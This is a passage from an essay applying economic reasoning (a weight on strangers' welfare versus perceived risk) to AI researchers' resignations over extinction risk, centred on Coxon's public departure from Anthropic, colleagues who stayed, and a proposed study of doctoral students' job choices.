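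The missing reason could be the effect of the resignation itself. The day after Coxon announced it, Mills reported that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, and Gizmodo noted that he already had a Wikipedia article. If he expected a public resignation to lower the chance of catastrophe by one microdoom, it would save 8,000 people in expectation. A θ of six millionths, about 2,400 times smaller than the first estimate, would then be enough to justify giving up the same $500,000.

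Coxon would have had more money if he had waited until November, but forfeiting the shares made him more credible. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Critics often suspect that companies' warnings about superintelligence are advertising meant to make their products seem powerful, and a warning from a shareholder is easier to dismiss on those grounds.

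Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. The shares matter more as a source of wealth than as a conflict of interest, since he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic. Under logarithmic utility, someone with $10 million loses only about an eighth as much welfare by forgoing $500,000 as someone with $1 million does. Coxon's wealth isn't publicly known. He has said that the financial cost hardly affected his decision, which could mean that he cares a great deal about other people or that he doesn't need the money.

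His beliefs about the future also make the money harder to interpret. A person who expects a catastrophe by the end of the decade has fewer years to enjoy a fortune, so even someone with a θ of zero might decide to spend those years with friends instead of working long hours at a lab.

Coxon says he first decided just to leave, because "I thought I can't be part of this anymore", and concluded afterwards that resigning publicly could be useful, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. His account is closer to George the chemist's refusal to take part in weapons research, or to Andreoni's warm glow, than to a calculation about δ that weighs expected deaths. It suggests he wasn't seeking fame when he decided to go, although the hope of being heard may have affected when and how he left.

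Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that the former employee made his decision alone and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his message. This is weak evidence of his motives, because a sincere person about to criticise a powerful employer would probably ask for advice too. Some supporters of faster AI development nevertheless see it as evidence of a coordinated plot.

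His earlier choices may be more revealing. While Coxon was at OpenAI, a friend tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. He was already worried about superintelligence, but he assumed that governments would coordinate to slow things down if necessary. By September 2026 he had lost that confidence. If his concern for strangers stayed about the same, he made opposite choices because his beliefs had changed, and anyone estimating his θ from his years at OpenAI would have greatly underestimated it. But his choices alone can't rule out that his concern grew.

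### The colleagues who stayed

Several people who publicly voiced the same fear as Coxon kept their jobs. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports. At OpenAI, Marcus Williams estimated a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

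Hubinger, Marks and Williams may care about strangers as much as Coxon does. Hubinger and Marks work on making AI safer, and Williams monitors AI agents, so all three could believe that leaving would increase the danger. They may be wrong, and they have an interest in believing it, but this doesn't show how much weight they give to other people. They may also have more to lose than Coxon did after four months, which would raise b.

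Even if Marks is right that senior staff are the most worried, there are several possible explanations. They may know more about the technology, or they may have enough influence to think that staying is worthwhile. Anthropic has also attracted people who worried about AI before they joined, and those who arrived early have had the most time to be promoted.

NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists three reasons people give for building something they think could cause extinction: the benefits outweigh the risk, nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and someone less responsible would otherwise build it first. All three are claims about what the work achieves, and a person with any θ could make them. If researchers said they did it for the house and the car, as in Nielsen's anecdote, an observer could more confidently infer a low θ, but few would say so under their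 own names.

Other people leave a lab but stay in the field. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and later wrote that "we may not survive this". He may have had the same θ as Hubinger but thought his work would do more good outside a lab.

### Signing and leaving

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, Nolan reports. Signing such a letter doesn't require giving up any pay, and it is harder for an employer to punish 1,300 people than one.

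The sacrifice matters because an action that requires little of people doesn't distinguish well between those who care a little and those who care a lot. The researcher in the worked example needed a θ of only about four billionths to endorse a slowdown. The signers of the July letter may also have disagreed about whether to slow down yet, since people can want the tools for a slowdown without wanting to use them now.

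A resignation can reveal more. Suppose only half of a lab's staff care strongly about the people their work puts at risk.

| Action | Share of those who care strongly | Share of the others | Chance that someone who does it cares strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the letter | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Resign over the risk before vesting | 2% | 0.1% | 95% |

A signature raises the chance that someone cares strongly from 50% to only 60%, while a costly resignation raises it to 95%. Staying lowers it only to 49.5%, because almost everybody stays. Under these assumptions, we can infer almost nothing about how much the remaining colleagues care when one person resigns.

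The true percentages could be very different. If people who want to become famous also resign before their shares vest, the second row becomes less informative. A costly resignation doesn't necessarily reveal altruism either, since someone with a low θ and a very high estimate of δ would also leave. The cost is mostly evidence that the person isn't just saying what people want to hear.

Signals that require little sacrifice can still be useful. A researcher who signs a letter has no obvious reason to lie about wanting the tools, and 1,300 signatures make it harder for a chief executive to claim that only outsiders are worried. Signing may also have required more sacrifice in July than it would have in September, when, according to Hindustan Times, leaders of rival labs publicly agreed that it was time to slow down.

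### Which resignations people hear about

Others had left frontier labs over the danger before Coxon did. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the "world is in peril". Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had given warnings like Coxon's at least four times since 2023. He thinks the message's reach and the political climate were new.

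The resignations that make news are an unrepresentative sample of the people who act on their fears. Journalists can easily find someone who posts a dramatic statement, but not someone who leaves for the same reason and tells their manager they want to spend more time with their family. They are even less likely to hear about people who turned down an offer and never worked at a lab. If 200 people refuse to join because of the risk, 20 leave quietly and two resign in public, newspaper readers will hear about fewer than 1% of them.

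Publicised departures can also make danger seem a more common motive than it is. Most people leave jobs for ordinary reasons, such as boredom or a better offer, and seldom announce them. Those who do speak publicly are not all worried about the same thing. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reports that Sharma mentioned bioterrorism and pressure to set aside what matters most. NDTV reports that Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon that permitted "killer drones". Counting all these departures as resignations over extinction risk would exaggerate how many people have left for that reason.

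Wealth probably also affects who speaks out. Mills presumes that most earlier resigners had worked long enough for their shares to vest. Someone who supports relatives, or who needs the lab's sponsorship to stay in the country, may be just as concerned about the risks but remain silent. Public resignations would then reflect researchers' freedom to leave more than their level of concern.

### A study that could separate weight from belief

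A better study would begin before the participants had jobs to defend. Economists could recruit several hundred doctoral students in machine learning, pay enough that most of those invited would take part, and measure θ and δ separately.

To measure θ, the economists would offer choices with real money and known effects. A student might choose between keeping $20 and sending $5,340 to a charity that prevents deaths from malaria. That is $267 for each dollar given up, the rate that corresponds to the break-even weight in the worked example. If the economists carried out one in 200 of these choices, picked at random, a sample of 600 students would cost about $16,000 at most. In another version, the $5,340 would already be promised to the charity, and taking the $20 would cancel the donation. Comparing the two versions would show whether the students treat harming people differently from failing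 to help them.

The students would then say how much extra pay they would need to accept various jobs. Some job descriptions would include the job's effect on the risk, such as an increase of 0.01 microdooms, or 80 expected deaths, after allowing for the possibility that somebody else would otherwise fill the post. A student who wanted an extra $800,000 over four years to do that work would have a θ of 0.001.

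The same student would also say how much extra pay they would need to take a real job at a frontier lab, without being told how much the job adds to the risk. If they asked for only $8,000 to compensate for the danger, and their θ was still 0.001, they must think that the job adds about one in 10 billion to the risk. The economists could then conclude that this student would join the lab mainly because they believe δ is very small. Another student might ask for $8,000 in both cases, which would imply a θ of 0.00001 and a δ of one in 100 million. Both students would accept a $3 million surplus, but only the second would do so mainly because of a low weight, θ.

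To test whether beliefs drive these answers, the economists could tell a random half of the students how long labs actually take to fill similar posts. If vacancies last much longer than the students expected, those who care about their marginal effect should ask for more money, while those motivated by warm glow should change their answers much less.

The study would need to follow the students into the job market, because refusing $3 million in a questionnaire is easier than refusing a real offer. Once the students received offers, the economists could record every salary and compare each student's choice with their prediction. Students who accepted offers they had said they would refuse might have changed their beliefs or overestimated their own scruples, so the economists would have to measure both again.

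Vesting dates offer another test without questionnaires. If labs shared anonymous records, researchers could compare how many people left just before and just after their shares vested. Many people leaving for ordinary reasons would wait for the money. If those who left because of the danger waited just as often, money would seem to matter to them about as much as to anyone else. If they often left before vesting, as Coxon did, that would be evidence of a stronger motive, though it would take dozens of cases to be convincing.

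Some students would probably give answers that fit no value of θ. A student who would refuse the harmful job at any salary has a rule against taking part, and a very large weight would misdescribe that rule. Another might ask for an extra $50,000 whether the job added 80 expected deaths or 8,000. This could be one of the most common answers, since people in other experiments pay little attention to the number of victims.
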